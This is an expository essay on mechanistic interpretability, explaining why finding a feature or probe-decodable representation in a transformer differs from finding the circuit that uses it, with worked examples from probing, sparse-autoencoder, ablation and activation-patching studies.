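# Why finding a model's representations is not the same as finding the circuits that use them

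## What features and circuits are

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that examines the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to explain how it arrives at its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says this work is needed because engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Training sets billions of numbers automatically, and nobody writes down what any of them is for.

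Researchers who study a model's internals may find where it represents something, such as the state of Texas. They may also find the computation that leads from a question to its answer, with Texas as one step. The first finding does not establish the second, because a model can represent Texas while answering a question about Texas without using that representation to produce the answer.

### Inside a transformer

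The models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words, fragments of words and special characters) and produces new tokens one at a time. It first looks up a long list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. A stack of layers (96 in GPT-3) then updates the list at each position, one layer after another. A final multiplication turns the list at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, with higher scores for likelier next tokens.

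The running list at each position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Because layers only ever add, the stream at any depth is a plain sum:

stream after layer L = embedding + the outputs of every attention layer and every MLP layer up to L

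The residual stream may have hundreds of numbers per position in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel, and each head does two separable jobs. It computes how much attention to give each position up to the current one, and it copies some of the information from those positions, weighted by that attention, into the stream at the current position. If a question mentions Dallas early on and ends in "is", any information about Dallas that affects the next token must reach that last position through attention heads.

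MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time and contain the neurons. A neuron multiplies each number in the stream by a weight and adds up the products. It then passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, which in the original design turns negative totals into zero. The layer multiplies its neurons' outputs by a second set of weights and adds the result to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one, as do the neurons in the layers above. All communication between these two groups of neurons has to pass through the stream.

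Researchers say that a layer "reads from" the residual stream when it multiplies the stream by its input weights, and "writes to" it when it multiplies its activations by its output weights and adds the result. Suppose the stream had only two numbers, and an early neuron added (1, 0) to it. A later neuron with input weights (1, 0) would receive a 1 from that addition, while one with input weights (0, 1) would receive nothing from it, although the same information is in the stream. Elhage and colleagues multiply an earlier layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights to measure how much the later layer reads of what the earlier one wrote. They call the products "virtual weights". We can see from the stream alone that information is there, but we have to look at the downstream weights to learn whether any later layer reads it.

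### Features and circuits

Weights are the numbers a network learns during training, and they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a particular input, such as a neuron's output or the residual stream at one position. A representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something, such as a word's part of speech or the state a city is in.

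A feature is a unit of representation that researchers can label, usually a single neuron or a direction in activation space. A list of a thousand activations, for example, can be treated as a point in a thousand-dimensional activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the thousand numbers, and the feature's strength is how far the point lies along that direction.

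Researchers define "feature" differently. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, admit that their notion of a feature remains fuzzy. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation both to predict a concept and to be causally relevant to it. That is a reasonable standard for a finished result, but it makes causal relevance part of the definition, even though researchers have to test for it. The looser definition, a unit someone can label, leaves the causal question open.

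A circuit is a set of a network's parts or features, with the connections between them, that together compute some behaviour. The parts can be whole attention heads and MLP layers. Some researchers look for the parts that suffice to reproduce a capability across a whole dataset, while others look for the features that produced one answer to one prompt.

The clearest early illustration comes from a vision model. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay they wrote while at OpenAI, studied an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found a family of neurons that detect curves, each neuron tuned to a different orientation. They offered seven arguments that the neurons really are curve detectors. Four of these concern only what makes the neurons fire:

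- Images that the researchers optimised to excite the neurons came out as curves.
- The photographs that excited them most contained curves.
- Artificial drawings of curves excited them, and straight lines and sharp corners did not excite them strongly.
- When the researchers rotated an image, one detector gradually fell silent as the next in the family took over.

The other three arguments come from the circuit. First, Olah and colleagues read the weights leading into a curve detector and found an algorithm they could follow. An earlier, cruder curve detector feeds the later one through a five-by-five grid of weights, and the positive weights in that grid lie along a curve. Early detectors for the opposing orientation inhibit the later one. Second, they read the weights leading out and found that the later neurons that rely on the curve detectors, which they call "client" features, respond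 to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. Third, they set all the weights by hand to implement the algorithm as they understood it, and the handmade version closely mimicked the original.

From the first four arguments alone, a researcher could say with some confidence what those neurons represent, but not how the network computes that representation or what it does with it afterwards.

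### Superposition

Curve detectors are a lucky case, since each one is a single neuron. The same network has another neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons like this, which researchers call polysemantic, make circuits harder to find. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between concepts, and nobody can consider those connections separately.

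The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons and letting the features overlap. Olah and colleagues thought they saw this in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. This works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, and it frees neurons for other purposes.

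In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on synthetic data to find out when networks depart from the ideal case in which each neuron fires for only one visual feature. They found that overlap between features helps when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, but that it has a drawback they call interference.

Two neurons can represent three features if each feature has a direction in the plane at 120 degrees from the other two. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, then measuring along its own direction gives 1, and measuring along either of the others gives −0.5. That −0.5 is interference, and a neuron that turns negative numbers into zero removes it. But if the first two features are both active at strength 1, each measures only 0.5, half its true strength. So this works only if the features are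 rarely active together. More dimensions leave room for far more features, because although a space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

The extent of superposition in large language models is less certain than the idea's popularity suggests, and Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis. They note that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for every feature. There is also good evidence that some representations do not lie along single directions. Researchers may also have dismissed individual neurons as units of analysis too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) and Shilov, Fel and colleagues (*Large-scale Neuron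 Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, 2026) have found small groups of ordinary neurons that do identifiable jobs.

Still, the hypothesis shaped the field's tools. If concepts lie along directions that don't correspond to single neurons, researchers have to find those directions before they can do anything else, and for several years much of the field's effort went into finding them.

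### Features first, then circuits

*Zoom In* proposed that researchers identify features first and then study the circuits they form. Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic unit of neural networks, and people can study and understand them; weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand; and similar features and circuits form in different networks. Features come first because a weight of 0.3 between two unlabelled neurons is only a number. Once a researcher knows that one neuron detects wheels and the other detects cars, they can interpret the weight as part of an algorithm.

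Five years later, researchers were applying the same basic approach to commercial language models instead of image classifiers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes first identifying the features, then describing the circuits through which they interact to produce outputs. In the companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues add that identifying the features is not enough to understand the model, because one also has to know how they interact.

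*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step method for studying a network, in which researchers break it into components, form hypotheses about what each component does and how the components interact, and then test those hypotheses. It also describes the opposite approach, in which researchers start with a human concept and search the network for something that corresponds to it. Even a completely successful search can leave the rest of the network unexamined.

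In May 2024, Anthropic announced in *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* that its researchers had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few labelled directions. Amplifying some of these features changed the model's replies. But Anthropic also wrote that "understanding the representations the model uses doesn't tell us how it uses them", and that the circuits were still to be found. One reason is that all the features came from a single layer in the middle of the model, so they describe what is present halfway through the computation but not the steps before or after it.

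### What a Texas feature leaves open

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would probably work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. But Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model could instead have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training, so they traced the circuit to find out which it had done.

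Suppose a researcher has found a feature but not a circuit. She knows that the feature becomes active in text about Texas, and she finds it active while the model processes this sentence. That fits both the two-step account and the shortcut, since the name Dallas may activate the feature by mere association while the model reaches the answer by some other path. To determine which account is right, she would need to know at least four things that she can't learn from the feature alone.

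- What produced it? The obvious candidate is the word "Dallas", by way of some MLP layer that links cities to states. But other words in the sentence may contribute, and the feature looks the same either way.
- What reads it? The residual stream offers the Texas pattern to every later layer at that position, and attention heads can copy it to others. Only the heads and neurons whose input weights line up with it will respond, and there may be many of them or hardly any.
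- What do those parts compute from it? They might combine Texas with the request for a capital and so raise the score of "Austin" in particular. They might also do something much blunter, such as making every Texan place name a little more likely, Houston included.
- Does the answer depend on it? If she deleted the Texas pattern and the model still answered "Austin", then either the pattern played no part or a second path was able to carry the answer without it.

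## What finding a representation shows

A researcher who wants to find a model's representation of Texas has two main methods. She can choose a property in advance, such as whether a text is about Texas, and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the model's activations. Or she can train a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of features without labels, and search it for a feature that is active on text about Texas. Both methods find representations, but they support narrower claims than their results tend to suggest.

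### How a probe works

To build a probe for parts of speech, a researcher starts with sentences in which people have labelled every word as a noun, a verb and so on. She runs the sentences through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and records the activations for each word at one layer. Then she trains the probe to predict the labels from those activations and tests it on new sentences.

The simplest probe is linear. It computes one weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. A more powerful probe is a small neural network, with a hidden layer between the activations and the labels.

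If the probe does well on new sentences, the property is decodable, which means that an outside classifier can recover it from the activations. This doesn't show that the model has identified the parts of speech, because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples and may have learned to identify them itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve all the information in the input. Similarly, a big enough classifier could learn to label parts of speech from the spelling of words, but that wouldn't show that the spelling represents grammar.

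### Probes on random labels

Hewitt and Liang addressed this by training the same probe a second time, on meaningless labels. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model that isn't a transformer, using about 40,000 training sentences and 45 part-of-speech tags. For the second round, which they call a control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. If "dog" was assigned the adverb tag, it counted as an adverb in every sentence.

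Nothing ELMo has learned about grammar can help with this task. To score well, a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang therefore compare the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
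| Neural network, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real tags but very differently on the random ones. The largest probe learned the meaningless random tags almost as well as the real ones, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% on the real tags. Even the linear probe got 71% of the random tags right, so it can memorise a good deal too. When Hewitt and Liang moved to a harder task, predicting which other word each word depends on grammatically, the large neural probe scored slightly higher on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

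Selectivity can also change the conclusion drawn from comparing two networks. A linear probe labelled the parts of speech of 96.6% of words correctly from ELMo's second layer, and 96.3% from an untrained network that scrambled ELMo's word vectors. Selectivity differed much more, at 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network. Accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo's second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that the probe can easily read each word's identity from the untrained network and use it to predict the label. Word identity is harder to read from ELMo's second layer, so the probe there has to rely on something the model learned.

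Control tasks measure a probe's accuracy on random labels, on the assumption that this accuracy comes entirely from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) casts doubt on that assumption. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.48% on random tags, even though other tests in the paper suggested that it was unusually selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure accounts for the probe's complexity without the careful tuning that selective probes need.

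Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the standard check in their 2026 survey. The control probe needs access to any shortcut the real probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when researchers copy them into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state is. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another.

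Some probes clearly outperform their controls. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes probes on networks that track parity (whether a count is odd or even). The real probes were right at least 99.97% of the time, while the control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%. Results like these are strong evidence that the activations contain the information.

### Information the model does not need

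A model may encode information it has no use for. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training models on a task in which a certain property could not help, then probing for that property.

Researchers trained models to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. From a dataset of about 393,000 sentence pairs, they kept roughly 70,000 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Because tense never varied in these pairs, it couldn't help a model find the right answer. They trained one set of models on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of the full dataset, in which tense did vary. Then they probed both sets of models for tense.

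In one typical pair of models, the probe identified the tense 82.8% of the time in the model that didn't need it and 82.9% of the time in the model that did. Guessing would give 50%. Probing for whether the subject or the object of a sentence was singular or plural gave similar results.

Much of this information came from the word vectors the models started with, which had been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these vectors with random ones, accuracy on tense in one model fell from about 82% to 61%. But the models that didn't need tense still encoded it about as well as the models that might have needed it.

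The researchers sorted the sentences by tense automatically, and their sorting matched the benchmark's own tense labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably slipped in. They also ran a cleaner version with artificial data, in which a network had to decide whether two strings of *a*s and *b*s began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at a random place in half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still tell whether a string contained a *c*, with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks encoded the *c* less well, so spare capacity may partly explain why the networks encoded it at all.

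None of these models was a transformer, but the problem is likely to be worse for large language models. They must predict what comes next in any kind of text, so they are likely to carry information that a particular answer doesn't require. Neuroscientists have found the same gap in people. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

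### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can only find what a researcher thinks to look for. Researchers hope that a sparse autoencoder, which learns its own features, can undo superposition.

Let x be the list of activations at one position in one layer. An encoder computes a strength fᵢ for every feature i in the dictionary, and a decoder adds up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, to produce an approximation x̂ of the original:

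fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The encoder weights eᵢ determine which patterns in the activations turn feature i on. ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so most features can be completely off. The numbers aᵢ and b are constants that the autoencoder learns along with everything else. Training adjusts all of these to minimise a loss:

loss = average over many x of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ ]

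The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the approximation. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strength of each active feature multiplied by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the feature's direction. The constant λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could make the penalty tiny just by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate.

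Suppose the activations consist of a single feature at strength 10, its direction has length 1, and λ is 5. If the autoencoder gives the feature strength f, the loss is (10 − f)² + 5f. The loss is 100 if the feature stays off and 50 if f is 10. It is lowest, at 43.75, when f is 7.5, so the autoencoder turns the feature on but gives it too low a strength. Researchers call this shrinkage. If the true strength is only 2, the loss is lowest at f = 0, so the autoencoder leaves the feature off.

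Both terms of the autoencoder's loss depend only on the activations and the dictionary, not on what later layers do with the activations or what the model outputs. So the autoencoder may drop a weak signal that matters a great deal to the output, and devote features to a strong one that no later layer uses.

### Scaling Monosemanticity

In 2024 it was still unclear whether sparse autoencoders would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of them on the residual stream at the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On a typical token fewer than 300 features were active, and together these features accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

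The best-known feature is for the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge, and weaker ones include similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It is also active on images of the bridge, although the autoencoder trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues fed the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several other languages, and this was the most active feature every time. (When they amplified it far beyond its normal range, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge.)

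*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested whether the Golden Gate Bridge is reliably present in the text when Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for it is active. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations on a scale from irrelevant to a clean match, and the strong activations scored highly. Measuring the reverse, whether the feature is active whenever the bridge comes up, was harder because it requires an unbiased collection of text about the bridge.

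The dictionaries were incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues could find features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended heavily on how often it appeared in the training text. They estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion working features. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million, because about 65% of its features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

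Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set of features. They expected that extracting every feature from every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training Claude 3 Sonnet had. A missing feature also doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. As they note, a feature for large non-capital cities and one for New York State would together be enough to identify New York City.

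### Features in random networks

Nobody can examine 34 million features by hand, so researchers have language models do it. In automated interpretability, one model reads passages on which a feature is active and describes the feature. A model then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. In a common version called fuzzing, it reads passages with some words marked and judges whether those words activate the feature. If its judgments are accurate, the description gets a high score.

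Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked what these scores look like for a network that has learned nothing. They trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. One version kept the original word embeddings, and another randomised those too. They also used the models as they were before any training.

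In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, and reconstruction measures were often similar too. But the fuzzing scores did fall to about chance when Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared. In smaller models, the trained networks scored more clearly above the randomised ones.

One likely reason a random network can have interpretable features is that the input text already has sparse structure. Any particular word is absent from most passages, and a random network may scramble the word's embedding without destroying the information about which word it was. An autoencoder can then find a feature that is active only on that word, which makes the feature easy to describe. Heap and colleagues offer this as speculation, along with the possibility that random networks add some sparse structure of their own.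 One could also argue that a random network performs a simple computation when it preserves its input, and that the autoencoder describes this computation correctly, but the network did not learn it.

The features did differ in a way that the standard scores did not capture. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if the model were building more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, features mostly responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer.

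Heap and colleagues also say that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* has good examples. One feature is active on the name of a function that adds numbers. It is active on "bar" when the code defines bar to add, or merely to call another function that adds, but not when the code defines bar to multiply. Another feature responds to the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not to the same typo in ordinary English. It also responds to division by zero.

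A feature that only detected a word could not behave like this. For the feature to respond to whether bar adds, the earlier layers must somehow have combined the name with its definition, sometimes by way of a second function. I find this convincing evidence that not all features are artefacts.

But Templeton and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so we can't tell from them how many of the millions of other features are similar. The examples also show only the result of a computation. The addition feature shows that by the middle layer the model has computed what bar does, but not which attention heads looked up the definition or how the layers below followed the call to foo.

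### Dictionaries that disagree

The contents of a dictionary also depend on its size, which the researcher chooses. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The features in the larger dictionaries were more specific. All three dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, so counting the features in one of them doesn't establish how many representations of San Francisco the model has.

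In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether any dictionary gives a complete list of basic units. They inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some could replace features the smaller one already had. Others improved its performance, so they must have captured information it lacked.

A larger dictionary can capture features that a small one leaves out, but some of its features aren't basic, so the largest dictionary isn't necessarily the best. Leask and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of another autoencoder, to see whether the features themselves break down into parts. The features often broke down into combinations of features like those in a smaller dictionary.

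The researcher's choice of dictionary size partly determines which features a sparse autoencoder finds. This complicates any plan to find the features first and then work out how they connect, because the autoencoder doesn't recover a single natural set of parts. Leask and colleagues still think that sparse autoencoders can be useful, and suggest choosing the size that suits the task. The features may also reflect a more stable structure. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which individual features changed between training runs, while the broader regions of activation space that they covered stayed much the same.

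### A state at one point in the network

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from the activations at some layer, researchers can say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might encode another concept, such as the topic of the request, that affects both this layer's activations and the eventual refusal. Similarly, a good description of a sparse autoencoder feature predicts when the feature will be active, but doesn't show that the feature causes anything.

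A more accurate probe or a larger dictionary would not solve this, because both methods work only from the activations at a given point. Applying them at every layer produces a series of separate descriptions. Suppose a researcher could decode Texas at layer 15 of a model reading about Dallas, but not at layer 10. She would know that the information became easier to decode between those layers, but not which heads or neurons made the difference, or whether anything after layer 15 used the information.

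## Telling whether the model uses what it represents

Probes and sparse autoencoders can show that information is decodable from a model's activations. Researchers often want to make a stronger claim. They may want to claim that the representation is influential, meaning that artificially altering it changes the output, or that the model uses it, meaning that the model's own later computation reads it on ordinary inputs along a path they can identify.

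In the earlier sentence about Dallas, Texas is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations. The Texas pattern is influential if overwriting it with the pattern for California changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". To show that the model uses the pattern, a researcher would have to find heads or neurons that read it when the model runs without intervention, and show that they raise the score of "Austin".

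### Ablation, patching and steering

To test for influence, researchers change some of the activations partway through a run and let the rest of the model continue as normal.

Researchers ablate part of a model by deleting it, for example by setting an attention head's output to zero or removing one direction from the residual stream. If the model's answers get worse, they depended in some way on the deleted part, at least for the prompts tested. But almost any deletion can do damage, so researchers should compare it with an arbitrary deletion of the same size. A deletion that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, since a second path may have produced the answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that some backup components become active only when something disturbs the usual ones.

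Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Makelov and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher runs the model on that sentence and saves the activations of one component, such as an MLP layer. Then she runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but replaces that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. Patching a component is more informative than deleting it because patching tests for a specific change in the answer, which damage alone is unlikely to produce.

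She can also patch a single direction and leave the rest of the component alone. If A and B are the component's activations on the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum sentences, and v is a direction of length 1, then:

patched activations = B + (v · A − v · B) v

This takes out however much of v was in B and puts in the amount from A.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, or multiplies a feature's strength, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. It shows that the direction can change the output in a particular way, which is useful for controlling a model. But researchers often steer at strengths the model would never reach on its own, so the same effect may not occur on ordinary inputs.

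All three interventions support claims about influence, and Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate the limits of those claims. If changing the activations at some layer makes a model refuse, researchers can say that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but they can't yet say that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals).

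### Deleting what a probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used ablation to test whether a model uses the properties that probes find. They studied BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and deleted the directions it relied on from BERT's representations. They repeated this, training each new probe on what was left, until a probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT's output layer still produced the right word.

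They ran two checks. First, they deleted the same number of random directions to see how much damage a deletion of that size would do regardless of which directions were removed. Second, they gave the model the deleted labels back and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovered, the deletion had removed little that mattered besides the property.

In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to produce, and it produced that word correctly about 94% of the time before any deletion.

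| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
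| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but deleting this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Grammatical relations were harder to decode, and deleting them left BERT almost unable to produce the right word. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and how much deleting the property hurt predictions. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a property can be easy to decode without mattering to the next layer.

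The table gives only weak evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. To delete them, the researchers had to remove nearly all of the model's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage. The evidence is much better for the 12 part-of-speech tags, where the targeted deletion did far more damage than the random one and accuracy recovered when the researchers gave the labels back to the output layer.

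In another version of the experiment, BERT predicted hidden words from their context. Deleting the 12 tags cut its accuracy on determiners, such as "the" and "a", from 82% to 17%, but its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT often replaced grammatical words with words that carry content, so that "and" became "rotate" and "of" became "say".

These results apply only to the end of the network, because the researchers deleted information after BERT's last layer. BERT may well have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues deleted information about them from the middle layers, BERT got somewhat worse at guessing hidden words.

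The method also removes only what a linear probe can read. After the researchers removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers could still recover it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 percentage points below normal. Either the information had survived in a form that linear probes cannot read, or later layers had recomputed it.

### Influence through a dormant path

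Only the output layer uses the activations after BERT's last layer. A change made earlier in a model could affect many components, including some that play no part in its ordinary computation.

Makelov and colleagues constructed a tiny network to show how this can mislead researchers. It takes in a number x, computes three hidden activations (x, 0, x), and then computes its output from them:

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

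Here h₃ carries the input x to the output. Although h₁ also contains x, it is disconnected because its output weight is zero. Makelov and colleagues call h₂ dormant because it could affect the output but is 0 for every input.

Suppose a researcher patches this network along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) when x is 1 and (5, 0, 5) when x is 5. To patch from the run with 5 into the run with 1, she adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂, raising their sum from 1 to 5. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

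After the patch, the network gives the answer for x = 5, even though h₃, which normally passes on the input, still has a value of 1. The difference between the two runs came from h₁, which can't affect the output, and the patch moved some of that difference into h₂, which can. The researcher might wrongly conclude that this direction is how the network passes on its input. If she had replaced h₁ and h₂ completely, she would have got (5, 0, 1), and the output would have stayed at 1.

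Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a book to", the model predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced a circuit for this in 2023. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and later heads use that signal to attend less to "John" and copy "Mary". The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found that it contributed little.

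Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction in that MLP layer anyway, using distributed alignment search, which optimises a direction until patching it has the desired effect on the output. They then patched between sentences with the two names in opposite orders and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A score above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

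Patching the direction found in the MLP layer removed 47% of the model's preference for the right name. Patching only the part of that direction that the layer's output weights can read removed 13.5%, and patching the whole layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream removed 141% of the preference, and patching only the part that the name-copying heads can read still removed 128%.

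Directions like the one in the MLP layer are probably common. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space don't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which suggests such directions needn't come from anything the layer has learned.

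### Is it really an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group developed distributed alignment search, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the method revealed something true about the networks.

In the toy network, the direction (1, 1, 0) varies with x on ordinary inputs and contributes x to the output through the output weights. The direction (1, −1, 0) also varies with x, and contributes −x. So the network computes x, but it is equally correct to say it computes x − x + x. On this view, the patch changed one of two contributions that usually cancel.

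Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden activations gives an equivalent network in which (1, 1, 0) takes the role of h₃. But a similar rotation in a real model would have to mix different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream, and there is evidence that components have different functions. They also think it unlikely that strong contributions routinely cancel almost exactly. Their view seems more plausible for GPT-2, especially given the result with random weights, though none of this proves it.

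Wu and colleagues also criticise the test for the illusion, which keeps only the part of a direction that the output weights can read. For h₃, the direction (0, 0, 1), that part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject h₃ even though it obviously carries the signal.

However, this result depends on the direction's length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the formula for patching requires, the patched activations are (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. (Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but it makes it smaller.) The rescaled test also gives 5 for (1, 1, 0), so it can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Wu and colleagues are still right that passing or failing this test doesn't settle whether a direction describes the computation well.

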